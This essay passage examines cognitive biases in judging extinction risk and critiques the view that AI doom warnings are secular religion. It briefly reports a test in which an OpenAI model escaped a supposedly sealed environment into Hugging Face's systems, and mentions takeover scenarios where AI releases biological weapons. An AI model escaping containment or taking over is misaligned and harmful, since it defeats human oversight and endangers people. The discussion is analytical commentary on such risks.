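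Researchers still find scope neglect, but they have learned more about when it occurs. Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the bird study, reviewed the research in a foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues. He wrote that it was still difficult to show that answers respond to scope, partly because each person in such tests sees only one number. Shoppers, by contrast, can compare the goods on the shelf. Answers respond more to size when people choose among options that differ in size.

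Charities can use this to raise more money by first asking donors what they would give to help one child, and only then asking for a gift to help a group. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues repeated the original experiment on a large scale in *Unit Asking*, with appeals for children, animals and the environment, and again found that the method raised donations.

So people can take account of numbers when they have something to compare them with. Most people hear about catastrophic risks one at a time, in a news story or a film, and scope neglect is worst when people consider risks separately. This is a better argument for studying the dangers together than the one Bostrom and Ćirković gave.

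### Waiting for someone else

Bystander apathy is a different kind of error, since it concerns what people do more than what they believe. In one experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three participants sat in the room together, at least one of them reported it 38% of the time. When a participant sat with two of the experimenters' accomplices, who ignored the smoke, the participant reported it 10% of the time.

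Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, staged a seizure. Each student sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and on one of them a speaker began to choke and beg for help. Before the speaker fell silent, 85% of the students who thought nobody else could hear had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

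Yudkowsky gets this result wrong. He writes that five bystanders helped the victim 31% of the time, and that larger groups are less likely to act "not only individually, but also collectively". But 31% is the rate for a single student who believed that four others were listening. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one helps is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

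With P = 0.31 and n = 5, the chance that at least one bystander helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as with a lone bystander. But help came later in the larger group. By Darley and Latané's calculation, a lone bystander had about a 50% chance of having helped within 45 seconds, while a group of five had no chance.

The smoke experiment supports him much better. If people in groups of three had behaved as people did alone, at least one person would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but this happened in only 38%. The groups probably reported it less often because their members could see one another. Each person looks around to find out whether there is an emergency, sees calm faces, and decides there isn't one. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The students on the intercom could not see anyone, but they could still leave it to someone else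 to respond, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Research supports the bystander effect, but the effect is modest and depends on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less when the situation looked dangerous. In an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

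Victims of real street conflicts usually get help. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa in *Would I be Helped?*. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would. A larger crowd contains more people who might help, even if each person may be less willing to act.

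Fischer and colleagues think danger weakens the bystander effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. This is good news for victims of street violence, but it is less relevant to extinction risks. Anyone on the street can see a fight, whereas well-informed people disagree about whether engineered viruses or AI are an emergency at all, and they watch one another for clues. Their situation is closer to the smoke-filled room experiment. Yudkowsky suspects that people who wait to find out why nobody else is reacting are themselves part of the reason.

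### Detailed stories and long lists

People often find a story more convincing when it has more detail, although every added detail makes it less likely to be true. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked 88 students to rank statements about her by probability. The students ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller" 89% of the time. That ranking must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

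A second experiment rules out the explanation that the students read "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. The researchers offered 125 students $25 each if the sequence they picked came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Of these students, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green, even though the shorter one must come up whenever the longer one does.

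Forecasters make the same mistake. One group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure. In another study, business students about to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home but $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip.

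When people judge catastrophic risks, the error leads them to overestimate the probability of a detailed account of how AI or a particular enemy destroys the world. It also leads them to give too much weight to detailed reassurance. If a technology is safe only while five separate conditions all hold, the failure of any one of them makes it unsafe.

The total risk of extinction is higher than the risk from any one scenario, because extinction could come about in many ways and only one of them has to happen. People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will occur, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. Seven independent events with a probability of 90% each will all happen only 48% of the time (0.9⁷), while at least one of seven independent events with a probability of 10% each will happen 52% of the time. Someone can therefore worry too much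 about each disaster they have read about in fiction and still worry too little about extinction as a whole. Removing details from a scenario helps correct the first mistake, but correcting the second requires listing more of the ways extinction could happen.

### Too sure, before and after

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 of the 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In another group, the share outside fell from 34% to 19% after training and feedback. Experts also did badly. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, and none of the ranges contained it.

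People are also wrong too often when they claim near certainty. In a study of causes of death, participants who put the odds that they were right at a million to one or more were right 90% of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert calls a disaster a million-to-one chance, without actuarial data or a well-confirmed model, the true odds are more like 20 to 1 against. He admits that the conversion is inexact, but the problem is more serious than that. The participants were choosing between two causes of death, so guessing would have made them wrong half the time. Most disasters that anyone can imagine never happen, so an expert who dismissed one would usually be right even by guessing.

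A sounder version of the argument is based on the chance that the expert's reasoning contains a mistake. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or 11 in a million. The physicists who planned the Castle Bravo nuclear test made a mistake of this sort. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but it was 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

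Overconfidence also affects plans. Psychology students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they expected and a week longer than their worst-case forecast. People who plan to have a safeguard ready before a dangerous technology arrives should expect similar delays.

After an event, people exaggerate how predictable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski gave participants the facts a city had when it decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, and asked whether a flood was likely enough to make that decision negligent. Of those who knew only those facts, 76% thought no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, and the figure was 56% with a direct warning about hindsight.

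Yudkowsky thinks hindsight makes preventing disasters look easier than it is. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold, and there had been warning signs. But to prevent the accident without hindsight, engineers would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious. If people believe past disasters were easy to foresee, they may also assume that they will see the next one coming. They also draw narrow lessons, as when the US authorities banned box-cutters from aircraft after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

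### Liking and disliking a technology

People who use the affect heuristic judge particular facts by a general good or bad feeling. Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. The information about one had no logical bearing on the other, but people who learned that the benefits were lower judged the risks to be higher, and those who learned that the risks were higher judged the benefits to be lower. This inverse relationship between judged risks and benefits was stronger under time pressure.

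Most people have little except such a feeling to go on when they judge a future technology. Yudkowsky offers himself as an example. He once expected AI to bring the greatest benefits of all, and felt no anxiety about it. After studying the subject in more detail, he still expected the benefits but now thought that the most powerful technologies also posed the hardest risks. Joy's "sense of calm" after reading about nanotechnology looks like the same mistake. But the heuristic works just as well in reverse, and someone who finds AI or nuclear power repellent will tend to exaggerate the danger and overlook the benefits.

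### A separate mode of thinking

Yudkowsky also suspects that thinking about extinction causes a separate error. Scope neglect would explain why people care little more about eight billion deaths than about a hundred million, but not why some seem to care less. He has met people who would never hurt a child but who respond to the idea of extinction by saying that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. He calls this entering a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own rules, where people no longer treat deaths as bad or think that detailed predictions require expertise.

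Yudkowsky thinks people neglect the largest risks because they judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Human extinction would include the deaths of one's own child, one's friends and everyone in Paris. People who would be horrified by any of these can discuss "the end of the world" calmly, because they know the phrase from myths, films and philosophy books. Like Hughes, he thinks old stories shape how people respond to modern dangers, but Hughes looked mostly for strong feeling in those responses, while Yudkowsky is struck by the lack of it.

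Indifference to human extinction would be a mistake if it were inconsistent, as when somebody condemns each of the deaths but is unconcerned by the total. But a person may sincerely believe that the end of humanity would be no great loss, perhaps because of what humans do to animals. Yudkowsky presents all this as an "anecdotal observation" and notes that there were no experiments on the psychology of existential risk when he wrote. Psychologists have since begun to ask people about extinction directly.

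### Which way the errors push

Of the errors on this list, scope neglect most clearly leads people to neglect large risks. Availability also does this when people have no examples to recall, as does bystander apathy when the danger is ambiguous. Hindsight bias probably does too, if it persuades people that disasters give clear warning. The conjunction fallacy makes people overestimate the probability of a single detailed story, but a related error makes them underestimate the chance that at least one of a long list of possible disasters will happen. The affect heuristic can work in either direction, depending on whether a person likes the technology. Overconfidence makes estimates too extreme, so correcting it should raise a forecast of one in a million and lower a forecast of 99%.

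The list therefore doesn't prove that people neglect extinction. Nobody knows how strongly each error affects judgements about extinction, so nobody can add up their effects. A critic of doomsayers could also use the same experiments to argue that films make an AI takeover easy to imagine, detailed scenarios make it seem likely, dislike of technology companies makes it seem worse, and forecasters are too sure of themselves. Yudkowsky warns readers against using the research to attack opponents, and says that anyone who suspects an opponent of bias should first find factual mistakes. By the same rule, anyone who claims that people neglect extinction has to show it from the dangers themselves and from what people do about them.

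### Neglect without any error

Governments can fail to prepare for a danger even if everyone involved judges it correctly. In *Public policy towards catastrophe*, another chapter of the 2008 book, Richard Posner asks why governments had prepared so little for the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If such a tsunami comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, he writes, it kills an average of 2,500 a year. Teaching coastal residents the warning signs, installing sirens and improving emergency services would have saved many lives, and would probably have cost less than the losses prevented.

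Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, explains this neglect by the incentives of politicians, who hold office for only a few years. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a politician who spends nothing on preventing it has about a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term before it happens. The investor and writer Nassim Taleb, whom Yudkowsky quotes, makes a related point about the rewards for prevention. Its cost is easy to calculate, but when nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the precaution worked or was never needed.

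Free riding is the other main cause. When a danger threatens many countries, each would like the others to pay. Suppose a defence costs $1 billion and would prevent an expected $20 billion of losses worldwide. A country that would bear 1% of those losses gains only $200 million from the defence, so it would lose money by paying for it alone. Small and poor countries may wait for rich ones to act, and the rich ones may hold back to discourage this. Posner notes that holding back doesn't work if the large countries are determined to go ahead anyway.

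He adds three causes. Officials have so much to deal with that they ignore any risk below a certain threshold, some governments are too weak or corrupt to take precautions that would pay for themselves, and even well-run poor countries can afford to spend less per person on safety. Teaching people about probability would not remove these causes. They call for different remedies, such as treaties that share the cost, or agencies whose staff stay on after an election.

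Posner's other example shows that the obstacles are not fixed. He complained that NASA, with a budget of over $10 billion, spent only $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids. Astronomers have since found nearly all of the largest ones. Asteroids are an easy case, though, because scientists can estimate the odds from past impacts and one rich country can pay for the search by itself. Neither is true of engineered diseases or AI, and controlling those technologies would require rival countries to restrain themselves as well as spend money. (Posner also has a way of working out what probability a government's spending implies, which belongs with the figures on spending.)

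### From the laboratory to extinction

Even if these experiments are sound, they may not reveal much about how people judge the risk of extinction. A student who misjudges the roll of a die loses at most $25. People may think harder when their survival is at stake, and governments can hire specialists and debate their figures for years. The bystander research partly supports this doubt, because the presence of others hardly affected people's willingness to help once the attacker looked dangerous.

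Yudkowsky replies that people in these experiments make mistakes because they don't know how to do better, and that raising the stakes does not teach them. Researchers have often found that paying people for correct answers leaves a bias in place, and one team offered participants in China the equivalent of three months' salary.

Experience seems to improve judgement more than financial incentives do. When financial analysts judged stocks they knew well, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, as economic theory predicts. With unfamiliar stocks, they relied on a general impression and rated the stocks they thought were good as both safer and more profitable. Surveys of what people would pay for goods show a similar pattern. In a study that Boyle cites in his foreword to Desvousges and colleagues, what people said they would pay for strawberries did not differ significantly from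 what others actually paid. But across 28 studies of hypothetical payments for various goods, the median overstatement was 35%.

Nobody has experience of buying and selling protection against extinction, or of revising forecasts after it happens. If people correct their errors mainly through practice, errors about extinction should be the most persistent, whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk. Smaller disasters offer some practice, but people can draw the wrong lesson from them, as residents of flood plains did when they assumed that the last flood was the worst possible.

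## The view that warnings of technological doom are religion in secular form

While Yudkowsky wanted to explain why people ignore warnings of extinction, other writers use religion to explain why people issue them. They argue that engineers and philosophers who no longer believe in God are retelling an old Jewish and Christian story about the end of the world, with computers in place of angels. Scholars first made this argument about the promises of technology. Journalists and political critics later applied it to the warnings, especially in the autumn of 2026.

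### Technology and the hope of salvation

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that religion and technology, which most people see as rivals or at least as separate parts of life, have been a single project in the West for about a thousand years. Christians of the early Middle Ages saw the practical arts as a distraction from God, or at best a comfort for fallen humanity. Monks then began to see them as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost, and as a sign that a new age was close. Scialabba's review of the book, *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, describes Benedictine monasteries full of watermills, clocks and metal forges, at a time when Hugh of St Victor and others taught that the mechanical arts would restore humanity's likeness to God. Noble follows this hope through Francis Bacon and Newton to the twentieth century, with chapters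 on atomic weapons, space exploration, AI and genetic engineering.

Scialabba points out that Noble meant his title "literally and historically", not as the loose analogy people sometimes make when they call Marxism or vegetarianism a religion because its followers are so devoted. The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology* (2011) quotes a stronger statement, that modern technology and modern faith "are merged, and always have been".

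This causal claim is hard to establish. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* offers a simpler explanation, that people wanted better tools anyway, and in a Christian culture they had to show that true religion approved, or their neighbours might suspect them of worldliness or magic. Inventors would write piously about their inventions under either explanation, so pious quotations can't show which is right. Technology may even have influenced religion, since Scialabba suggests that the horse collar and the iron plough changed daily life so much that theologians took a new view of the practical arts. Chinese inventors developed printing, gunpowder and the compass without any hope of regaining Adam's perfection, so technology in general does not need this motive, even if some European inventors had it.

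Noble thought that engineers who dreamed of transcendence had neglected basic human needs, and the publisher's summary of his book describes the bond between religion and technology as a threat. He therefore treated the faith of the people who build technology as a reason to worry about it. Later critics rarely mention this conclusion, and those writing in 2026 dismiss worries about technology on the grounds that the people who hold them are acting on faith.

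### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, applied the idea to robotics and AI in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He found three main elements in the ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to enter it in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books about robots and AI, especially those of Moravec and Kurzweil, whose forecasts Hughes had also compared with the Christian story.

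The alienation in these books comes from having a body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of a person's death. In the new, virtual world, people who have copied their minds into machines live for ever as software. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that Moravec and Kurzweil expect to bring back the dead by simulating them so precisely that the copy is as good as the original. Human and machine minds then spread through the universe and turn its matter into something that thinks. Like the ancient writers, both men regard this outcome as inevitable, but they attribute it to evolution rather than God's plan.

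The order of events matches too. In Revelation, the thousand-year reign comes before the old world perishes and the New Jerusalem appears. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, see the same two stages in the belief that machines will first create a paradise on Earth and then replace all biological life.

Such a detailed resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Geraci calls the beliefs "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". His best evidence is a comparison with Japan. Shinto, the indigenous religion, recognises a sacred power in trees, rocks and things that people make, and Shinto priests performed rites in factories when the first industrial robots arrived. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, though he has said nobody can be sure a robot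 will ever be conscious. Japanese people can therefore give robots a place in religious life without expecting to leave their bodies. But the comparison covers only two cultures, which also differ in industry and popular fiction, so it can't isolate the effect of religion. Geraci also remarks that the American authors, nearly all of them atheists, use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority. An author who borrows a theme to persuade readers may have come to believe the forecast for other reasons.

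In the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduce, Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci ignores the history of race and colonialism. For warnings of doom, the more important limit is that Geraci studied writers who looked forward to the machines, and did not show that people who dread them got their fear from the same source.

### How well the pattern fits the warnings

Critics have nonetheless found each part of the apocalyptic story in warnings about AI, beginning with a corrupt present. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. A reviewer of the book in the New Statesman (2025) finds one complaint throughout Yudkowsky's work, that the world is not good because people die. This may describe Yudkowsky fairly, but it explains his early hopes for AI better than his later fears. People who want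 to stop machines from replacing the present world must think it has something worth saving, and thinking it rotten would instead give them a reason to let the machines replace it.

Beth Singler, a scholar of digital religion at the University of Zurich, compares the Singularity with the Rapture, in which God lifts the chosen up to heaven. In her comparison, reported in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), superintelligence does the saving instead of God. Both events are sudden, close at hand and impossible to reverse. A full-scale nuclear war would also have these features, however, so predicting a sudden break does not by itself make a forecast religious.

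The story also needs an elect, a small group who understand what is coming. The historian Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, writes of a "small caste of initiates" who believe they are overseeing a process that will soon deliver the last judgement. He borrows the idea from Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to bring about the end of history by human means. Researchers who warn about AI also claim to know more than the public. But they expect to die with everybody else, whereas the elect in Revelation and the early adopters in Moravec's books survive.

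The last similarity to religion is the expectation of salvation or damnation. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, told Gilman that people expect AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between", and that this seemed silly to him. He expects technology to make life slightly better while creating new problems. His criticism is fair to anyone who recognises only the two extremes, but a person who gives extinction a 10% chance has not said what would happen in the other 90%, which could include many mixtures of good and bad.

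Warnings of technological doom differ most from religious apocalypse in what follows the disaster. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* describes a typical warning in which people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and it outwits them, gains enormous power and "ultimately" destroys them all. This story has no new Eden after the destruction. A companion page from the Council says that stories about AI, like religious ones, treat upheaval as the necessary beginning of a better world, but it is discussing the utopian books of Moravec and Kurzweil. *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, by the philosopher Mudd, attributes the religious hope to people who want to speed AI up. They can imagine disease cured, work abolished and humanity living among the stars, and they may see going too slowly as the greatest danger. The people who worry about AI have far less to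 picture, because extinction by a superintelligence is described to them in terms of probabilities and technical failures, and nobody has experienced anything like it.

### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he had left the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data (TechSpot, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, 2026). Coxon wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also called for more coordination across the industry and argued that decisions about safety should not stay inside the companies (Kanchwala, *'It Could Kill Us All By The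 End Of The Decade'*, 2026).

Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed and that competition kept them building it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

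The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, found the uproar strange because the claims were old, and Bostrom had published a book about them in 2014. Ball thinks the public reacted so strongly because AI companies had spent years setting the terms of the debate. They drew on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. In this story, a machine that only a genius can build must be very dangerous, and if technical progress is also a law of nature, nobody can refuse it. Ball therefore wants critics to challenge this framing, and thinks the probabilities matter less.

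In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepted that the researchers Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. But he suggested that alarm can help to sell a product, since one that might end civilisation must be very powerful, and he complained that nobody had asked Hubinger where the 10% came from.

Hubinger should answer that question, but it applies equally to low estimates, because a confident statement that AI will not kill everyone also rests on judgement. If Ball sets the probabilities aside and argues only about framing, he can show that the companies gain from the story, but not that the danger is small.

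Ball's main example is a test in which an OpenAI model escaped from what was meant to be a sealed environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts data and AI models. Newspapers wrote that it had "gone rogue". Ball, following the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, replies that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and mistakenly left a route to the internet open, and that its staff could have shut the model down at any time if they had been paying attention. He is right to hold the company responsible. But people who fear AI also expect companies to be careless with it, and being able to shut a model down is little reassurance if it depends on staff paying attention.

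A stronger version of the charge that the warnings serve the industry is that they lead developers to invest more in AI. An article from Religion News Service compares people who predict an AI catastrophe with prophets who urge sinners to repent. According to the article, fear of extinction does not seem to deter developers but persuades them to spend even more, so that the superintelligence they regard as inevitable will be safe. Marks's account of his own company is similar, because a firm that believes a less careful rival will build superintelligence first can treat the danger as a reason to hurry. Coxon's case fits the charge less well, because he gave up his job and asked for outside control over decisions that the companies now make themselves.

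Wallens (2026) argues in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It* that warnings of technological doom conceal reactionary political aims. She traces these aims to TESCREAL, an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with each donation) and longtermism (which puts the welfare of future generations first). Gebru and Torres connect all seven with twentieth-century eugenics. Wallens also asks why the companies don't shut their systems down if they think extinction is near.

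Fear of rivals is one answer to Wallens's question, since the other firms would carry on if one stopped alone. That answer is also very convenient for the firm, and she is right to press the point. Her account of the ideology is less convincing. Hughes was also a transhumanist, but he was a social democrat who criticised apocalyptic talk about technology. People can therefore be transhumanists without sharing one kind of politics or believing in doom. Even if every member of these movements held reactionary views, their estimates of what AI can do might still be correct.

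### Shape, causes and truth

Critics often move, without saying so, from the claim that these warnings resemble religious ones in form to the claims that they have religious causes and that they are false. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a warning can resemble a religious one without having religious causes, and it can have religious causes and still be true.

A critic can show that a belief resembles religion in form just by comparing texts. Geraci has done this thoroughly for Moravec and Kurzweil. The resemblance is weaker for people like Coxon, who expect a catastrophe with no paradise after it.

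To show that religion caused someone's belief in technological doom, a critic would need to trace how religious ideas reached that person. Science fiction is one likely route. Geraci names Arthur C. Clarke and other novelists as influences on Moravec in *Engineering Prophecies*, and novelists can pass on religious stories to readers who have never read the Bible. But people can also come to fear superintelligence through argument. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned, as Vinge did later, that machines more intelligent than people could design still better ones. Good may have been wrong about how far this would go, but his argument has no religious premise, and readers of any religion or none can follow it.

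A religious cause would not make the belief false. Noble lists Newton and Kepler among the scientists who hoped to recover the knowledge that Adam had lost, but nobody rejects the laws of planetary motion for that reason, because astronomers can check them against observations. The origin of a belief matters more when no such check is available. If someone would keep expecting doom whatever AI systems did, others can learn nothing about AI from that belief. So critics who use the belief's religious origin to argue that it is wrong should also show that believers ignore evidence, for instance by comparing their predictions with what happened.

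*The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) compares today's talk of doom with a sermon of 1014, in which Archbishop Wulfstan of York told the English that the world was "nearing the end". The world did not end, and Robbins concludes that elites are obsessed with the apocalypse while most people have bigger problems. But Wulfstan was right that England was in serious trouble. Viking armies had been burning English towns for years when he preached, and the Danish prince Cnut conquered the country two years later. King Æthelred had responded to the Vikings in 1009 with three days of national prayer and fasting, which failed because it did nothing to stop their army.

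Some scholars of religion, including Singler, distinguish how people describe the risks of AI from whether AI is dangerous. She said in a debate in November 2026 that she was asking only the first question. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, replied that the religious language was no reason to dismiss the danger, and complained that politicians had failed for a decade to take warnings about AI seriously. They could both be right, although The Korea Daily presents them as opponents.

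Geraci has changed his position. In 2010 he wrote that the theology deserved public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". In 2018 he said that the likeness to religious prophecy calls the predictions into question, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. (How much failed prophecies should lower the probability of a new one is a separate problem.) He conceded that Kurzweil's charts of computing power are better evidence than a vision in the night, but thought the leap from existing products to godlike machines was too great. His example of an existing product was software that suggested short replies to emails. Eight years later Ball wrote about a model that had broken out of its test environment. The gap Geraci pointed to remains, but it has narrowed a good deal, and the likeness to Revelation was no guide to how fast that would happen.

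### Dates within a lifetime

Some critics see a religious motive in the dates that believers predict. In 2007 Kevin Kelly proposed that people who predict a wonderful technology tend to expect it just within their own lifetimes, which he called the Maes–Garreau law. He named it partly after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist who had collected colleagues' predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers. The dates tended to fall at about the time each colleague would turn seventy. If this pattern were general, it would suggest that fear of death influenced the forecasts more than evidence about computers did.

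Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the rule in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They gathered 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, going back to 1950, and compared the predicted dates with the years in which the predictors could expect to die. The dates did not cluster shortly before those deaths, as they would if Kelly were right. Instead, more than a third of the predictions put the event 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. A date about twenty years away is close enough to seem important, but few people will remember the prediction by then.

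Kelly's rule was about hopes. It is harder to see why anyone would find it convenient to predict their own death by machine, though they might enjoy the importance of living in the last days. The dates in recent warnings are also much too early to fit the rule. Coxon will be in his early thirties when the decade ends, about forty years short of the age of seventy.

They also do not fit the habit of saying "in twenty years". A forecaster following that habit in 2026 would name a year between 2041 and 2051. Coxon's date is about four years away. Hubinger's 10% covers the next ten years according to Ball, but only the rest of this decade according to Gilman. Christiano's warning of an AI takeover, which Forbes Australia reported in November, covers only the next three years. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, when its authors thought 2027 the single most likely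 year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) writes as if the scenario put the end of humanity in 2027, which he points out was then only six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the AI releases its biological weapons in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the date of the decisive advance in AI, with extinction some time afterwards. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and has given no date for it.

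So forecasters have moved their expected dates earlier, whereas a prophet whose date has passed normally has to postpone it. This could mean that forecasters are responding to what AI systems can now do, or that they are exciting one another. Croft's remarks in the November debate support the first explanation, since he said that the speed of progress had surprised even the companies and forced them to revise their timelines repeatedly.

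Kelly has a newer argument, which he put to Gilman in 2026. He thinks the Singularity will always seem to be "about to happen", because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before it takes off. The mathematics supports him up to a point. If the ability of AI systems doubles every d years, then s years after any starting date it will have grown by a factor of

2^(s/d)

An exponential curve drawn in any year and scaled to fit the page shows the same steep rise at the right-hand edge, because its shape does not depend on the starting date. Unlike an exponential curve, von Foerster's population curve goes to infinity on a particular day. But AI does not have to reach infinity to be dangerous. If systems had to become a thousand times more capable before they could overpower people, and their capability doubled every year, they would reach that threshold in about ten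 years. Whether such a threshold exists, and how close it is, depends on facts about AI that can't be inferred from the shape of the curve.

A short deadline makes a forecast easier to check, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose a reader is undecided between a forecaster who puts the chance of a takeover within three years at 50% and another who puts it at 1%. If three years pass without a takeover, the reader should favour the second forecaster by about two to one, because the first had given that result a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.99. This is evidence against the first forecaster but not a refutation. A prophet who says that a flood is certain on a named day takes a much greater risk, because the prophecy is refuted if no flood comes.

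### When the date passes

Critics of doomsayers have often cited *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), one of the most famous studies in social psychology, which examines what believers do after a predicted date passes. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told her followers that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue them first. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group, posing as believers, as did several paid observers. They reported that the group had made little effort to win converts before the date. When no saucers came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The members telephoned the newspapers and began to seek publicity. The psychologists concluded that committed believers who support one another will cling to a belief that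 events have disproved and try harder to convert other people. They thought the same process might explain the rise of Christianity.

Archival material is evidence against almost every part of this account. For *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) went through Festinger's papers, which the University of Michigan had recently unsealed, and the flying-saucer magazines of the period. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two main followers, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. *When Prophecy Fails* states that apparently none of them printed his letter, but a magazine printed it in September. On 18 December Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

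The psychologists also classified similar events differently depending on when they happened. When a man came to sell Martin a burial plot in early December, she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as energetic recruiting.

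Riecken, a psychologist, did much to produce the behaviour he was there to observe. Martin had decided that Riecken had a high spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry. In the early hours of 21 December he mocked her first attempt to explain why no saucer had come, and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was losing his faith and begged for help, and Laughead answered with a long speech that included the words "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside, looking ecstatic, and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened, began to write, and produced the message about the cancelled flood. Laughead's speech and Martin's message are the two most striking signs of persistent faith in the book, and both resulted directly from Riecken's performance.

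The faith did not last long. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting, and the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later founded another group under a different name. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy of 1954 or the message that replaced it.

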